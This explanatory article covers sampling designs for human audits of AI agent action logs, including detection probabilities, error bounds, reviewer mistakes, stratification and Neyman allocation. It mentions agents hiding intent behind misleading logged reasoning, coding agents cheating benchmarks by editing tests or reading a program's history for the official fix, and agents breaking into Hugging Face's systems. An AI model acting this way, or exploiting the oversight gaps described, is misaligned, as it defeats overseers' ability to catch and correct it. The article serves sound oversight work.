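# Sampling strategies for auditing AI agent action logs, and how to choose a size measure

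## Agent logs, human audits and the terms of sampling

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to work on a task. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages and changes settings on live systems, mostly without a person watching. The software around the agent records each step in a log. To audit the log, people later read entries from it and decide whether each one shows a harmful or unauthorised action.

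Agents produce far more log entries than people can read, so auditors read a sample, and what they find depends heavily on how they draw it. Survey statisticians and financial auditors have worked on the same problem for decades, and most of their sampling designs carry over to agent logs. These designs work best when the auditor knows in advance which entries matter most, but nobody fully knows this for agents.

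### What a log holds

An *action* is one logged step, and a *session* is all the actions an agent takes in one continuous piece of work. The record of an action typically gives the tool the agent called, the arguments it passed (which file, which address, what text), the result, the time, and the permissions the agent had. For example, the record of a file edit might list the edit tool, the path of a billing script, twelve lines replaced, success, 14:02:07, and an account with write access to the repository.

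Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, treat any record produced by using the system as log material. This includes the instructions and messages given to the model, its responses and tool calls, the tools' outputs, and metadata such as timestamps, error codes and counts of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, sort similar material into three kinds of record: the agent's actions and their outcomes, its reasoning and plans, and the data it exchanged with the outside.

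Some logs include the model's reasoning, depending on the model and the setup. This gives the auditor a stated motive for each action, which is useful but weak evidence on its own. Zhang and colleagues point out that a compromised agent may record misleading reasoning to hide its intent. An auditor who finds "routine cleanup" logged as the reason for deleting a table should still check the table.

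A single entry is often too little to judge by. Reading a customer database and sending an email are both ordinary actions, but an email sent right after the database is read may be a leak. Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest reading the turns around a moment of interest, for example five before and five after. Auditing one entry therefore takes longer than reading one line.

### What a log leaves out

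Some gaps in agent logs are deliberate. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note that the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent, can in principle see every input but may choose not to store them, out of respect for users' privacy. An auditor can then see that the agent sent a file to an outside address, but not whether the user asked it to.

Other gaps come from the log format. Zhang and colleagues worked with browser logs that recorded each click as the number of a page element, without the text on the button or link. Such a record doesn't show whether the agent pressed "Preview" or "Publish".

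Agents can also start sub-agents to do part of a job. According to Chan and colleagues, methods for detecting this were lacking in 2024, and a sub-agent that runs outside the logging software may leave no entries at all. To prevent tampering, Zhang and colleagues kept their logs in an isolated environment that accepted new entries but let no agent read or alter old ones. They assumed that attackers could not get around this, an assumption that an auditor of somebody else's log has to check.

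Analysts also remove entries. When Dubois and colleagues prepared the logs of a cybersecurity test, they dropped empty and incomplete runs. That is sensible for scoring the test, but in an audit the same filter would exclude sessions an auditor would want to be able to draw, such as one that broke off halfway through a database migration.

Better logging would close most of these gaps, but it would do little about harm that appears late or is spread across many actions. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens résumés, interviews candidates and makes the hiring decision. Every entry in its log can be accurate and look unremarkable even when hundreds of its decisions share a bias, so inspecting single actions, however well chosen, is a poor way to find that bias.

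### Why people cannot read all of it

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem from inside the company that makes the Claude models. By August 2026, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half of the working week to read everything their agents produced.

Many other agents run in the background, without a person working with them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report, among other things, how well they oversee their agents' actions. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the company's figures for August: about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its main internal platform, and more than a billion decisions in the month. If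 a reviewer needed one minute per decision, reviewing a billion decisions would take about 16.7 million hours, or a month of full-time work for some 100,000 people.

Agent use is also rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% from September. Dollar value is only a rough guide to the number of actions, but if a log grew by 62% and reviewers read the same amount as before, the share they read would fall by 38%.

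*Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that outside evaluators also struggle to inspect the mass of records that agents generate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators used other agents to search for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this method had its own limitations and biases.

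### Audits and approvals

An audit takes place after an agent has acted, whereas approval comes before an action takes effect and determines whether it may go ahead. Approval has to cover every action in its scope, and it has to be quick because the agent is waiting. An auditor can spend an hour on one entry, look at what happened next, and leave most of the log unread. An audit cannot prevent the action it examines, but it can lead someone to repair the damage or withdraw a permission, and it can show how often things go wrong.

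In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) treat oversight as both tracking what agents do while in use and understanding what happened after an incident. One core approach they describe is using monitors to block an agent's actions before they cause harm.

The Business Times reports that an automated system at Anthropic screens every action on the company's platform before the agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in a billion. Only a later review can find the harmful actions that passed. Anthropic has an automated system for this as well, which flags between one and two cases per 1,000 in the records it reviews, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). A flag is only a reason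 to look closer, and the two systems do not necessarily count the same things, so the gap between the two rates is not the number of bad actions that the first system missed.

The word "audit" has several meanings in this literature. Zhang and colleagues use it for a language model's check of an action before it happens. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews actions after they happen, but a machine again does the first review. Below, "audit" always means a human's inspection of an action already in the log. The human looks for problems close to those listed in UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026): mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and unsanctioned strategies.

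### An example log

The sampling designs are easiest to compare on one set of numbers, and the ones below are invented. A company's agents take 100,000 actions in a week, and its staff have time to inspect 500 of them, which is the *audit budget*. The agents mostly write software, so most of the actions are reads and edits of files. Software development accounts for nearly half of the tool calls through Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A production change is a change to the live system that customers use.

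| Kind of action | Actions in the week | Potential impact of each | Total potential impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 80,000 | 1 | 80,000 |
| File edit | 18,000 | 5 | 90,000 |
| Outbound message | 1,900 | 50 | 95,000 |
| Production change | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| All | 100,000 | | 365,000 |

*Potential impact* means how much harm an action could do if it were wrong, as judged before the audit. The unit is arbitrary because only the ratios between actions matter. In this log, one bad production change counts as much as a thousand bad reads. Production changes are 0.1% of the actions but account for 27% of the potential impact. A real log has no column for potential impact, so someone would have to assign the values and might do it badly.

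### The terms

The *sampling frame* is the list the auditor samples from, here the week's 100,000 log entries. An action missing from the log is also missing from the frame. If a sub-agent deleted a backup and no software logged the deletion, no sampling design can select it.

The *sampling unit* is what the auditor draws, here one action. An auditor could instead draw whole sessions and read everything the agent did in each one.

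The *inclusion probability* of a unit is the chance, fixed by the design, that it enters the sample. If the auditor draws 500 of the 100,000 actions at random, each action has an inclusion probability of 500/100,000, or 0.005. This number doesn't measure how dangerous an action is, so an action with an inclusion probability of 0.5 may be harmless.

The *weight* of a sampled unit is one divided by its inclusion probability, and it is the number of units in the log that the sampled unit represents. An action with an inclusion probability of 0.005 has a weight of 200, so it represents itself and 199 others. An action with an inclusion probability of 0.1 has a weight of 10.

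A *stratum* is a group of similar units that the auditor samples separately. The 1,900 outbound messages could be one stratum, with 100 of the audits reserved for them regardless of what else is in the log.

A *size measure* is a number known for every unit before the audit, and the auditor sets each unit's chance of selection in proportion to it. If the measure for file edits is the number of lines changed, an edit of 300 lines is ten times as likely to be sampled as an edit of 30. The measure could also be something other than literal size, such as potential impact, if someone had a figure for each action.

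### Giving every action the same chance

The simplest design is the blind draw, which gives every action in the example log an inclusion probability of 0.005. Its advantages are that the auditor needs no theory of which actions are dangerous, and that an agent cannot lower the chance of inspection by making a bad action look routine.

The trouble is that, on average, 400 of the 500 weekly audits land on reads, 90 on file edits, 9.5 on outbound messages and only 0.5 on production changes. The chance that the draw misses any given production change is 0.995, so the chance that it misses all 100 is about 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 0.61, which leaves a 39% chance of inspecting at least one. To raise that to 95%, the staff would have to inspect about 2,950 actions a week, roughly six times their budget.

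The 39% overstates how well the design catches harmful changes, because it is the chance of inspecting at least one of the 100 production changes, and 99 of them may be fine. If exactly one is harmful, the chance of inspecting it is 0.005. With one such change every week, the auditors would wait an average of 200 weeks, nearly four years, before inspecting one.

Sampling rates in practice can be even lower. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated review samples only 0.2% of the traffic in one part of the company's internal traffic, and that the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part. If an incident had left 100 transcripts there, each with an independent 0.002 chance of review, the system would have had about an 18% chance of reviewing at least one.

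Practitioners already make a good case for unequal chances of selection. Dubois and colleagues advise oversampling rare but critical categories, such as mental health crises that make up only 5% of a set of conversations. UK AISI observes that potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task, which would favour sampling production changes over reads.

When the number of audits is fixed, the inclusion probabilities of all the actions in the log add up to that number. For 100,000 actions with a probability of 0.005 each, the sum is 500. Doubling the probability for each of the 18,000 file edits would take another 90 audits, leaving 90 fewer for the reads, messages and production changes. Any rule that favours some actions therefore makes others less likely to be inspected, including harmful ones that the rule's designers did not anticipate.

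## Finding harmful actions and estimating how many there are

A company may audit its log to catch harmful actions or to find out how many the log contains. Whether it is worth moving audits from some actions to others depends on which of these the company wants. Most companies want both, but a selection that is excellent for catching harmful actions can be useless for counting them.

Suppose an automated system gives every action in the example log a *risk score*, which estimates how likely the action is to be harmful. The staff inspect the 500 actions with the highest scores and find that 15 are harmful. If the scores are any good, the staff would have found far fewer in a random sample of 500, so this method works well for finding harmful actions. But it shows only that the log contains at least 15 of them. The other 99,500 actions had an inclusion probability of zero, so the inspected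 actions don't represent them, and they could include no harmful actions or 2,000. Because the staff chose the 500 for their high scores, the usual method of applying the sample's 3% rate to the whole log would give a meaningless estimate of 3,000 harmful actions.

The IRS, the US tax authority, also needs both to find individual cases and to estimate a total, and it selects a separate sample for each. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), it audits a stratified random sample of taxpayers to estimate the tax gap (the difference between tax owed and tax paid), and a risk-selected group to collect unreported tax. The researchers tested whether one sample could serve both purposes. Always choosing the most promising cases substantially biased the population estimates, while a method that combined random and focused audits could collect revenue more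 efficiently and still estimate the gap accurately. In general, one sample can serve both purposes if every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection, because weighting can then correct for the unequal chances.

### The chance of finding at least one

For catching harm, the number to calculate is the chance that the sample contains at least one harmful action. Suppose the log holds *k* harmful actions with inclusion probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on up to πₖ. The audit misses the first with probability 1 − π₁, the next with probability 1 − π₂, and so on. If the selections are independent, the chance of missing all of them is the product of these numbers, so:

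chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₖ)

Now suppose that 20 of the 100,000 actions in the example log are harmful. With 500 equal-probability audits every π is 0.005, and the chance of finding at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. A 95% chance would require an inclusion probability of about 0.139 for every action, which means about 13,900 audits, nearly 28 times the budget. (In a draw of exactly 500 the selections are not quite independent, because each selected action takes a place from the others. Here that changes the result by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.)

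Favouring some actions can raise or lower the chance of finding a harmful one. If the staff inspect all 100 production changes and one of the 20 harmful actions is among them, that action's factor in the formula's product is zero, so they are certain to find it. If all 20 are reads, the remaining 400 audits, spread evenly over the other 99,900 actions, have only a 7.7% chance of finding at least one, which is lower than with the blind draw.

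### When the audit finds nothing

With 20 harmful actions in the log, 500 random audits find none in about nine weeks out of ten. Finding none still limits how many harmful actions the log could plausibly contain. If a share *p* of all actions is harmful, the chance that *n* random audits find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound with 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

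For 500 clean audits the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 600 actions in the example log. If the log held 600 or more harmful actions, a random sample of 500 would come back clean in fewer than one week in twenty. A company whose 500 random audits found nothing therefore cannot yet rule out several hundred harmful actions a week, though the result doesn't mean there are probably that many. The rule applies only to random samples, so 500 clean audits of the most suspicious actions may be reassuring, but they can't be used to calculate a bound.

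Financial auditors do the same calculation in advance and call it *discovery sampling*. They decide what error rate would be intolerable, then inspect enough items to be fairly sure of seeing at least one error if the rate is that high. To rule out 20 harmful actions in 100,000, or 0.02%, the rule of three requires 15,000 audits that find no harmful action. The exact number is 13,900, as calculated earlier. The rule gives a somewhat higher number because it treats the log as endless, so it ignores that auditing a seventh of the log leaves noticeably fewer actions unchecked.

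Finding one harmful action in a sample of 500 also leaves the total very uncertain. Each sampled action has a weight of 200, so the estimate is 200 harmful actions, with a 95% upper bound of roughly 950. If the true number is 20 every week, the weekly estimate is zero about 90% of the time, 200 about 9% of the time, and 400 or more the rest of the time. These estimates correctly average 20, but no single week's estimate is close to 20.

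Pooling the samples from many weeks makes the estimate more precise. In a year the staff would inspect 26,000 actions and find about five harmful ones, which gives an estimate of around 20 a week with a typical error of about nine. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. It lists pooling days into weeks among the remedies for very rare violations. The drawback is that pooling makes changes slower to notice, since a yearly average can hide one very bad week.

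### Keeping part of the budget random

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply discovery sampling inside AI companies to test people rather than agent actions. An auditor picks a piece of research work, much of which AI may have written, and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the company pauses releases that depend on the work until they understand it well enough to do so. The arithmetic is the same as for a log, but the failure rates they consider are far higher than the rate of harmful actions expected in a log. They give the number of audits for failure rates of 5% to 25%, and the bottom row adds the example log with its 20 harmful actions.

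| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.02% (example log) | about 3,400 | about 10,900 | about 20,600 |

Seventeen audits per quarter are enough to expose a research department where 25% of the work is poorly understood. Bodkin and colleagues chose this as their main case because they are concerned about a general loss of understanding. They say that auditors need risk cues to find problems early when the failure rate is lower, and a rate of 0.02% is very low.

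Their numbers assume that auditors select at random and that failures are independent of one another. For single items drawn at random from a fixed list, the independence of failures hardly matters, because the chance of a hit depends only on how many bad items the list holds. It matters a great deal when auditors draw in groups. Suppose a quarter of the teams fail every audit, the other teams pass every audit, and all 17 audits come from three randomly chosen teams. The chance of finding a failure is then about 58%, not 99%. Agent logs have the same problem with sessions. If one session contains all 20 harmful actions and the auditors draw whole sessions, each with a probability of 0.005, they find the harm 0.5% of the time instead of 9.5%. (When they do find it, they find all of it.)

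Bodkin and colleagues give auditors wide discretion to choose audits based on importance, novelty or signs of weak human review. They also want some audits to be random, or stratified across the organisation, because a company can't track trends in the results if the selection rule keeps changing. Two details of their proposal would also work well for agent logs. First, auditors may drop a candidate that looks fine on closer reading, but they must carry out every audit selected at random. Second, the company reports the random or stratified audits separately from those prompted by risk factors, because a better risk score would otherwise look like a rise in failures.

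In the example log, the staff might audit the 400 actions with the highest risk scores and 100 drawn at random each week. The 100 random audits give only a loose bound for a single week. If they find no harmful actions, the upper bound is about 3%, or 3,000 actions, which is five times the bound from 500 random audits. If they find none for a year, the 5,200 random audits would bound the average at about 58 harmful actions a week, which is tight enough to be useful.

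Drawing part of the sample at random also helps catch harm, because it can turn up problems that nobody thought to score. hamel.dev's *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, a practical guide for developers, recommends including some random records in every batch. It warns that a classifier favours the problems it can already detect, and that selecting by user complaints misses whatever users do not report.

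*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a coding agent that was supposed to fix a bug in a program, but ran a command that lists the program's past versions in order to look up the official fix. When the researchers showed this action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether anything was suspicious, it called the action "a routine investigation step". It recognised the trick at once after they described it. A risk score from that model would have ranked the action low, so auditors could have found it only through a random draw or another kind of ranking.

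### How well rankings find what reviewers want

Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope, a tool that produces such a ranking without needing a description of the misbehaviour in advance. It compares groups of records, such as the actions of different models on the same test, and highlights actions that are common in one group and rare in the others.

The tool first has a language model summarise each action in two lines, one on what the agent did and one on why, leaving out task-specific details such as file names. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and the tool uses these to place all the actions on a two-dimensional map. At each point on the map, it subtracts the average density of the other groups from the density of the group under study. To produce a reading order, it scores each action by multiplying this difference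 by the action's distance to the nearest one already chosen. The reviewer therefore sees distinctive behaviour first, without reading many near-identical actions.

The researchers tried this on three sets of records from coding tests in which agents had cheated. One set came from ImpossibleBench, whose tasks can be passed only by cheating, and its targets were edits to the test files. In the other two sets, the targets were commands that exposed the answer in a program's history. Fixed rules marked the targets, and the researchers measured how far down the list the first target appeared, averaged over ten runs that each used a random half of the records.

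| Test set | Actions in the group under study | Share that were targets | First target, random order | First target, Hodoscope | Targets in the top 20, random order | Targets in the top 20, Hodoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 940 | 17.3% | 6 | 1 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| SWE-bench (iQuest model) | 4,006 | 3.3% | 29 | 3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| ImpossibleBench | 26,375 | 1.1% | 91 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

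On ImpossibleBench, a reviewer would reach the first target at the fourth action instead of the 91st in random order, about 23 times sooner. Much of this gain came from the comparison between groups. Without it, the first target came at rank 62 on average, and the rank varied widely between runs. A version that only spread its choices across the map needed 149 actions, more than random order. The true advantage could be larger, because the fixed rules recognised only clear-cut cheating and may have missed a subtler case before the fourth action.

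On the SWE-bench records, Hodoscope put a more modest 1.3 targets in the first 20 places, about twice as many as the random order, because it is designed to move on to other behaviour once it has shown an example. That is the right choice for an auditor who wants to learn what kinds of trouble exist, since one example can be enough. The Commit0 finding was new, and after the benchmark's maintainers removed the exposed history, the score of the model MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Once reviewers know the pattern, they can also search the whole log for it with a simple rule, which is how Zhong and colleagues could count 163 such actions. That count covers one known trick and leaves out other kinds of harm in the same log.

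An ordinary company log would be a harder test for Hodoscope, which needs a second group to compare with and loses much of its advantage if all groups misbehave equally often. Zhong and colleagues also warn that misbehaviour confined to very few runs may form no visible cluster. In the example log, 0.02% of actions are harmful, which makes them over fifty times rarer than the targets on ImpossibleBench. Auditing in random order would take about 4,760 audits on average to reach the first harmful action. A good ranking could save many of those audits, but nobody has shown that Hodoscope's ranking works when harmful actions are this rare.

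Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, tested a method at the cloud company DigitalOcean that needs less computation because it makes no calls to a language model. It uses simple rules to detect signals such as a user rephrasing a request, an agent repeating itself, a failed tool call or a word of thanks. The researchers drew three sets of 100 whole conversations from existing records of τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. They drew the first set at random, the second from conversations with at least ten user messages, and the third using the signals. Three experts then judged all 300 conversations without knowing how each had been selected.

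The experts found 82% of the signal-selected conversations informative, against 74% of the long ones and 54% of the random ones. "Informative" meant that the record gave a developer enough concrete evidence to form at least one plausible idea for improving the agent. A clumsy but harmless exchange or an impressive success could qualify, so the 82% is not a rate of harm. The judgement was also fairly subjective. Individual experts rated between 57% and 74% of the conversations informative, and their agreement was moderate (0.477, where 1 is perfect).

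The signals clearly beat the random draw, but their lead over the length filter could be chance (p = 0.232). The length filter had collected mostly failed tasks (70 out of 100, compared with 37 in the random draw). When Chen and colleagues adjusted all three methods to the same mix of failures and successes, the signals scored 77.6% and the length filter 62.7%. This adjusted comparison is the better argument for the signals, because it shows that they also found problems in conversations that ended well, such as policy violations and wasteful tool use.

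These results aren't comparable with Hodoscope's 23-fold saving. Because 54% of random conversations were already informative, even a perfect method could do only 1.85 times better than random sampling, and the signals did 1.52 times better. It is unknown how well they would find rare harm, and Chen and colleagues say they would miss a fluent, unremarkable conversation with wrong content. The signals help find informative conversations, but the 82% figure describes only the conversations they selected. The share in the whole pool has to be estimated from the random sample, which gives 54%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 64%.

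### Reviewers who miss things

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action they inspect, but real reviewers miss some. Their *sensitivity* is the share of inspected harmful actions that they judge harmful. To find an action, the auditors must both select it and recognise it, so we multiply each inclusion probability in the detection formula by the sensitivity. At 70% sensitivity, a probability of 0.005 becomes 0.0035, and the chance of finding at least one of the 20 harmful actions falls from 9.5% to about 6.8%. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 19,900 audits instead of 13,900. The bound after 500 clean audits rises from 600 harmful actions to about 860.

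To catch rare harm, it is better to read more actions once than to have two people read each action. If two reviewers make independent mistakes and either can raise the alarm, the pair catches 91% of the harmful actions it sees. On a fixed budget, however, the staff can then inspect only 250 actions, and the chance of finding at least one harmful action falls to about 4.5%. Panels can also improve sensitivity by less than this. Dobi and colleagues report a comparison from Pinterest in which the majority verdict of three professional reviewers recognised about three percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, for three times the work.

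### False alarms and the count of rare harm

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and call a harmless action harmful. This is a minor problem when the aim is to catch harm, because someone takes a second look and closes the case, but a much more serious one when the aim is to estimate how much harm there is.

Let θ be the true share of harmful actions, *r* the reviewers' sensitivity and *f* their *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless actions that they call harmful. The share they report, *m*, has two parts:

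m = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

In the example log, θ is 0.0002. With a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1%, reviewers who read all 100,000 actions would report 14 of the 20 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Their total of about 1,014 would be roughly fifty times the true number. If they read a random sample of 500 actions each week, they would report about five as harmful, and almost all of those reports would be wrong.

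False positives outweigh missed harm because nearly every action in the log is harmless, so even a small error rate produces many false positives. Missed harm can shrink the estimate only by the share that reviewers miss, here 30%, but false positives can inflate it by any factor if harm is rare enough. Dobi and colleagues have this problem when they use a language model to label content. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of its positives are false. They therefore tune the model mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping its sensitivity above a minimum.

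If *r* and *f* are known, the equation can be solved for the true share:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it turns the measured 1.014% back into 0.02%, or 20 actions. It works this well only when the auditor knows *f* almost exactly. If the false-positive rate is really 1%, an auditor who believes it is 0.9% would estimate about 165 harmful actions, and one who believes it is 1.1% would estimate about minus 125.

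Dobi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the uncertainty of the corrected estimate:

variance of θ ≈ [variance of m + θ² × variance of r + (1 − θ)² × variance of f] / (r − f)²

When θ is tiny, uncertainty about sensitivity contributes very little because it is multiplied by θ², while uncertainty about the false-positive rate counts almost in full. An auditor who wants to correct for reviewer error should therefore mostly check reviewers' verdicts on harmless actions. Estimating a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would require checking about 38,000 of these verdicts, which would take the example company's whole budget for 76 weeks.

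Rechecking only the actions that reviewers call harmful takes much less work. With about five false findings a week, a senior colleague could check each one carefully. If that colleague dismisses nine in ten of the false findings and keeps all the true ones, the effective false-positive rate falls to 0.1% and the measured total to about 114, which is still more than five times too high. Staff would see a false finding about once every two weeks instead of five a week.

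Auditors also have to measure reviewers' error rates on actions that are representative of the audit. If reviewers make more mistakes on long, technical actions, and the sampling design favours those, error rates from a convenient set of training cases will be wrong for the audit. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing their validation cases from the same probability sample as the measurement and weighting them the same way. For an agent log, that means sending a random subset of each week's audited actions, including those that reviewers judged harmless, to a more careful second reviewer.

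## Dividing the log into groups before sampling

An auditor who suspects that production changes are riskier than reads can use *stratified sampling* to control how many of each are audited. The auditor sorts the log into groups, sets the number of audits for each, and draws at random within each group. If the auditor reserves seven audits a week for production changes, the staff inspect seven every week, compared with an average of one every two weeks under the blind draw.

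The groups must be based on something the log records for every action, a requirement that Statistics Canada (2023) lists as a disadvantage of the method. In an agent log, the usual candidates are the tool, the agent's permissions and the environment (a test system or the live one). Statistics Canada's *Sample design* recommends making the members of each group as alike as possible in what the survey measures. For an audit, that means grouping actions with a similar chance of being harmful. Grouping by weekday, though easy, would not help if harm is equally common on all days.

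Because the groups have different sampling rates, the auditor estimates each one separately and adds up the results:

estimated harmful actions = sum over groups of (group size × share of the group's sample that is harmful)

If the staff inspect 60 of the 1,900 outbound messages and find two harmful ones, they estimate about 63 harmful messages.

### Equal and proportional allocation

To compare ways of dividing the 500 audits, suppose the company guesses a harm rate for each kind of action in the example log. The guesses below imply 50 harmful actions a week, more than the 20 assumed earlier.

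| Kind of action | Actions (N) | Guessed harm rate | Harmful actions implied | Standard deviation (S) | N × S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 80,000 | 0.01% | 8 | 0.010 | 800 |
| File edit | 18,000 | 0.1% | 18 | 0.032 | 569 |
| Outbound message | 1,900 | 1% | 19 | 0.099 | 189 |
| Production change | 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.218 | 22 |

The standard deviation measures how much the actions in a group differ from one another. If harmful actions count as 1 and harmless ones as 0, and a share *p* of the group is harmful, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It is zero when all the actions are harmless and largest when half are harmful.

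*Equal allocation* gives each group the same number of audits, which would be 125 here. But there are only 100 production changes, so the staff inspect all of them and divide the other 400 audits among the remaining groups, 133 or 134 each. *Proportional allocation* follows group size and gives 400 audits to reads, 90 to edits, 9 to messages and 1 to production changes. The blind draw produces almost the same mix on average, so proportional allocation is hardly more precise. The *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the true number, is 100 harmful actions with the blind draw, 98 with proportional allocation and 86 with equal allocation.

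Equal allocation can also do worse than proportional allocation. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, estimated how often the model GPT-5.5 answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They grouped its answers by the confidence the model reported and simulated 5,000 audits for each way of dividing the labels. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation and 2.46 under proportional allocation. Most of the answers fell into a few groups, and equal allocation assigned too many labels to the sparse ones. In the example log, by contrast, the small groups contain nearly half of the harm, so extra audits there are more useful.

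### Neyman allocation

If the standard deviations are known, there is a best answer. Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2021), in *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation*, trace it to Tchuprov in 1923 and Neyman in 1934. It makes each group's sample size proportional to the group's size times its standard deviation:

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / (N₁S₁ + N₂S₂ + … )

Here *n* is the total number of audits and *h* stands for any one group. The formula minimises the variance of the estimated total, which is the square of the standard error:

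variance = sum of Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ − sum of NₕSₕ²

Only the first sum depends on how the auditor divides the budget. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that one more audit in a group lowers that sum by Nₕ²Sₕ²/[nₕ(nₕ + 1)], and that always giving the next audit to the group with the largest reduction produces the best division for any budget. Starting from equal allocation in the example log, auditing one more read would lower the variance by about 35, and auditing one fewer message would raise it by about 2. Moving audits from messages to reads therefore lowers the variance until one more audit would give about the same reduction in either group, which happens when the sample sizes are proportional to N × S.

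For the example log, the N × S column adds up to about 1,580. Of the 500 audits, reads get about 253 (500 × 800/1,580), edits 180, messages 60 and production changes 7. The standard error falls to 70, about the same as with 1,000 blind audits. This is still larger than the 50 harmful actions the staff are trying to count, so they would have to pool many weeks under this design too.

Reads get half of the audits, even though they are the safest kind of action, because each sampled read represents hundreds of others. A small uncertainty about their harm rate therefore becomes a large uncertainty about the total.

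When audits take longer in some groups than in others, Morikawa and colleagues divide each group's N × S by the square root of the time one audit takes in that group. If an audit of a production change takes four times as long as any other, the ratio of production audits to other audits is half what it would be if all audits took the same time.

### Estimating impact instead of numbers

Now suppose the company wants to estimate the total impact of the week's harmful actions, and each harmful action does its full potential damage. The staff then multiply each group's standard deviation by that group's potential impact (1, 5, 50 or 1,000). For production changes, N × S rises from 22 to about 21,800, and the formula allocates 312 audits to a group with only 100 members.

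The usual remedy is to inspect the whole group (a *certainty selection*) and apply the formula again to the remaining groups and audits. Survey offices did this for years before Wesołowski and colleagues proved that it gives the best possible division. The second pass can assign another group more audits than it has actions, so the auditor repeats the step until every sample fits. In an artificial population of 20 groups, Wesołowski and colleagues needed three rounds and ended up with four groups to inspect in full. In the example log, one round is enough, and the remaining 400 audits cover 24 reads, 87 edits and 289 messages.

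With the guessed rates, the true totals are 50 harmful actions and an impact of 6,048. The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Reads | Edits | Messages | Production changes | Harmful actions found, on average | Standard error, number | Standard error, impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind draw (average) | 400 | 90 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 | 31,700 |
| Proportional | 400 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 0.3 | 98 | 21,900 |
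| Equal | 134 | 133 | 133 | 100 | 6.5 | 86 | 830 |
| Neyman, for number | 253 | 180 | 60 | 7 | 1.2 | 70 | 8,000 |
| Neyman, for impact | 24 | 87 | 289 | 100 | 8.0 | 175 | 620 |

The best allocation depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. The best design for counting harmful actions gives an impact estimate whose standard error exceeds the impact itself. With the best design for estimating impact, the auditor inspects only 24 of the 80,000 reads, so the count of harmful actions is less accurate than one from the blind draw. Equal allocation is not the best for either estimate here, but it does fairly well on both, so it is a sensible choice for a company that wants both.

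If the company only wanted to catch as many harmful actions as possible, it would inspect all 100 production changes and 400 messages and find nine on average. But then it would never inspect a read or an edit, and by its guesses reads and edits contain 26 of the 50 harmful actions.

An auditor can also have a good overall estimate but know very little about one group. If the seven production changes sampled in the count design are all clean, up to 33 of the 100 could still be harmful at 95% confidence. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* describes a method for avoiding this problem. The survey designer first sets how precise each group's estimate and the overall estimate must be, then looks for the smallest sample that meets all the requirements.

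### Choosing transcripts to read

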